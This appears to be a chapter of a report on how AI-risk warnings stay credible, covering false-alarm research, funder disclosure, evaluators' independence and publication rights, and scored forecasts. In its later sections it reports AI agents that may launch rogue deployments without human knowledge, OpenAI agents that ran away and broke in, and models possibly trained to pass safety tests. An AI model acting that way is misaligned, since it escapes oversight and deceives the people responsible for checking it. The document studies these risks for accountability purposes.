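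## Which safeguards keep warnings about AI credible?

Many of the misleading warnings described so far came from people who believed them. Greenpeace's activists trusted their oil samples, and Consumer Reports trusted a laboratory's settings. Safeguards therefore have to work on sincere people and address the particular pressures each group faces. For example, a public list of donors does little about a video channel whose viewers reward the word "murder", and a ban on company money does nothing about volunteers' need for a danger to hold them together.

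In the invented example, exaggeration was profitable when the extra income was greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss. A safeguard can reduce the extra income, or increase the chance of exposure or the loss. Silence about a funder needs a different remedy, because there is no report to check. The group needs the right to publish and enough money to survive if it does.

| Safeguard | Pressure it answers | Evidence that it works |
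|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing trust after a false alarm | Donors and viewers who reward exaggeration | Mixed, from weather warnings |
| Naming funders | Hidden ties to large donors and companies | Indirect: outsiders can find the ties, but the pressure remains |
| Refusing company money | Silence about a funder's products | Moderate: patient groups with company money tended to support the company |
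| Having several funders | Dependence on one donor's opinion | Weak: a sound argument with little data behind it |
| Firm rights to publish | Softened or missing findings | Moderate: one evaluator admits holding back to protect its access |
| Published methods and outside review | False claims that others can test | Good for test results, poor for forecasts of catastrophe |
| Scored forecasts | Inflated probabilities | Good in principle, but only for events that resolve soon |

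### Do false alarms cost trust?

Reputation restrains a group only if people notice its false alarms and listen less afterwards. Researchers call this loss of attention the *cry wolf effect*. American tornado warnings are a good way to study it, because one agency, the National Weather Service, issues them and checks whether a tornado followed. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms.

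Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 south-eastern states and compared their answers with five years of tornado warning records for their counties. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where forecasters had not observed a tornado after any warning. Yet a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. People's guesses about the local rate were unrelated to the true rate, and, surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

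Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualty records from 1986 onwards rather than people's own accounts. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm rates, even after allowing for the tornado's strength and the warning's length. The National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about the tornado that devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

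Both results may be right. People might react a little less readily after each false alarm without being able to say how many there have been, and a survey that relies on memory could miss the change. Another survey that Lim and colleagues describe, by Trainor and colleagues in 2015, fits this explanation. The actual false alarm rate did not predict what people believed the rate was, but it did predict whether they took precautions.

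Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which participants received forecasts of overnight temperatures and advice on when to spread salt. For some participants, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms, and for others, 38 of 56 (68%) were. Those who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate.

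Lim and colleagues seem to cite the same experiment for a different result, that lowering the false alarm rate did not make people comply much more. The two findings are compatible if a few extra false alarms reduce trust somewhat but having a few fewer doesn't increase it. A careful campaign group would then gain little trust by being more careful than its rivals, although a careless one would still lose some. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a newer study of the effect, said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* only that much research "hints" that people become reluctant to respond.

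Campaign groups probably face less pressure to be accurate than weather forecasters do. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, and everyone knows who issued it. A warning about AI may stay unresolved for decades, and its audience can't easily track the records of dozens of groups. If people who live under tornado warnings misjudge how often those are false, supporters of an AI group are unlikely to judge its warnings more accurately. A moderate loss of trust might also cost the small-donor group in the invented example much less than the $1.5 million that would deter it.

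Avoiding false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 forecasters have cut the share of tornado warnings that are false, but have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice. Another study in their review found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Similarly, an AI group that spoke only when it was sure would avoid embarrassment but might fail to warn of a real danger.

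### Naming the funders

Publishing funders' names makes it more likely that someone will notice a conflict of interest, but it does not remove the conflict. Disclosure is more useful when it includes dates and amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more to the research institute. It shows that Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026, 18 months after a gift of $8.5 million, so a reader can make a fair guess at when the institute will next need a large renewal.

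METR's public list of donors gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplies a tenth of the budget or half of it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to tightly restricted. METR may have good reasons to keep some of this private, but its public donor list may therefore be incomplete.

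When enough groups disclose their funding, outsiders can study a whole field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. The developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across companies, and some had received funding from the company whose model they helped to test. A small set of foundations, companies and governments paid for most of the outside work, a greater concentration than chance would produce. The study covers only disclosed ties.

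Disclosure can also hurt an honest group. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported in September that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. Somebody who sees Coefficient Giving on a group's donor list can dismiss its findings without reading them. But a hidden tie would presumably do more damage if a critic uncovered it later, so the group still has reason to publish the list.

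A conflict-of-interest policy goes further than a list, because it commits the group to acting on its ties. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. SaferAI publishes no such policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, even though its main funder was an early investor in Anthropic and a policy would take little effort to write.

### Refusing money, and what it costs

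METR's refusal of company money is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because a company cannot pressure METR by threatening to stop paying it. The refusal is also expensive. Barnes has explained that METR must judge increasingly complex arguments about the safety of new models, so it has to hire people who might otherwise work for the companies that make them. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries compete with those at the top AI companies. A smaller watchdog with the same rule might not be able to afford people who understand the models they test.

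METR also still depends on free use of the companies' models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classify a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot take it back at will, and free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. Across the 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa that they assessed, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the categories involve judgement, but METR is in a similar position. It decides what to test and how, but cannot run the tests unless the companies let it.

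SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological dangers, says in its published principles that it sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment. It says it never agrees to payment that depends on the results, and that it discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. This rule is weaker than METR's, since a company that disliked a report could decline to commission another, but a small evaluator can afford to follow it.

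The principles build on AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, wrote in 2025. Adan and colleagues list its main conditions as access to the model, adequate resources, control over the analysis and openness about methods. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard also covers payment that depends on results and when an evaluator should step aside from a case. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, while METR describes itself as a contributor.

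According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, speakers from both groups were due to appear at the forum's launch, along with staff from the RAND Corporation and AVERI, a new auditing nonprofit. Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, was calling for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. AEF-1 is voluntary, and SecureBio wrote its own account of how it meets the standard.

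A group that needs small donors could protect itself by separating its researchers from its fundraisers. It might allow appeals to use only figures and claims from its published research, and require a researcher to approve each appeal. This would cost almost nothing and would stop a 5% risk from becoming 20% in a December email, though fundraisers could still pick the most frightening true detail.

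### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and did not ask for the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved its non-public information for the report, it could withdraw without the public ever being told it had done so. Each company could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR noted a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

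METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting cuts, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to its main conclusions. A careful watchdog should leave out claims it can't defend, but avoiding comparisons is harder to excuse, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies was doing worst.

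The cuts also removed details that supported METR's main claims. If the companies' influence distorted the report, it made the warning milder, while critics who accuse evaluators of spreading fear would expect the opposite. The admission is credible because METR gained nothing by making it. One reader commented under the online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

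METR worked under similar terms when it investigated OpenAI's runaway agents with Redwood's chief scientist. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators took no payment, agreed in advance to answer seven questions, and gave OpenAI the right to redact their account. They said OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

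In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

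Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, but they can protect them without controlling an evaluator's findings. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers cannot remove results for being unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any cut affects its conclusions. But almost anything about an unreleased model could count as confidential, and SecureBio's principles do not name a neutral party to settle disputes.

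A law could give evaluators the access that companies now grant as a favour. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey the first attempts in the United States:

- Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.
- California will certify organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to use them.
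- Connecticut may choose up to five such organisations for a pilot programme.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. The Illinois law does not obviously change this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the law as requiring each developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

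Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No company could then punish a critical assessor by ending its contract. But the companies would all benefit from lenient assessors, so the assessors' independence would depend heavily on whether someone outside the industry chose who received the money. Kalkar and colleagues also want officials, not assessors, to decide which dangers need regulation. This separation would help answer the suspicion that evaluators find whatever danger their donors fear. Some of Kalkar's team work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would grow if states adopted such schemes.

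### Forecasts that somebody can score

Scoring makes an inflated probability costly even when the donor likes it. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A lower score is better. The group in the invented example believed that a hazard had a 5% chance of occurring and said 20%. If 5% is right, the two forecasts score on average:

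- honest forecast of 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- inflated forecast of 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.07

A group that exaggerates a danger therefore does worse over time, as does one that plays it down, but it takes many forecasts to show this. If a group gives ten separate events a 20% chance each, there is about a one in ten chance that none will happen, even if 20% is exactly right. If it gives 30 events the same chance and only one happens, the group should have to explain its forecasts, because the chance of one or none happening would be about one in a hundred if 20% were right.

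The AI Futures Project scored its own *AI 2027* predictions and published the misses, which other groups could do with little effort. Outsiders can't score a warning of extinction, but they can score a group's predictions about earlier steps, such as when an AI agent will first evade its developer's monitoring for a month. If a group refuses to name any such step, outsiders can't tell whether it would issue the same warning whatever happened.

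### Checking one warning

A reader might see a post claiming that AI agents inside the leading companies have gone rogue, with a link to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The reader can check the source, its stated uncertainty, its method, who paid for the work, and the group's past corrections.

Readers who follow the link to the source will find a weaker claim than the one in the post. METR defined a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but the post said that they had started them.

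METR was also specific about its uncertainty. It thought the agents did not have the means to make a rogue deployment very hard to stop, but limited this finding to the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It expected the danger to increase substantially "in the coming months", and the break-in by OpenAI's agents that July fits the expectation. But METR gave no number or date, so nobody can score the forecast. By December the companies have probably replaced the models the report describes, and METR has said it tentatively plans a new assessment in late 2026.

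The method is harder for an outsider to judge. METR ran its own tests on the companies' internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and drew on information from the companies and on published research. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to assess a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. Readers can partly assess METR's work because METR set out its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, but they cannot repeat tests on models that only the companies hold.

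Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra works at METR and was giving a personal view. If she is right, the evidence supports no claim much stronger than "plausibly".

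Many of METR's donors worry about AI and might welcome an alarming result. One way to look for their influence is to compare the report with what METR writes when it asks for money. METR's donation page calls the report "a pilot assessment of rogue deployment risk" and gives no frightening figure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) kept the word "plausibly" in its account of the finding. It also called the report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date, but any exaggeration there concerns METR's merits, not the danger. The pressure that METR describes came from the companies and pushed towards restraint.

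METR's record of corrections is short but encouraging. Its web page once listed finding new cybersecurity exploits as something AI systems would probably be able to do in future. METR has since removed the item, and a footnote explains that AI systems can now do this. This updates a forecast rather than retracting a claim, so it shows only that METR marks its changes. A more useful sign is that its donation page also advertises a randomised trial in which experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A group that wanted only to make AI look powerful would have had no reason to show donors that result.
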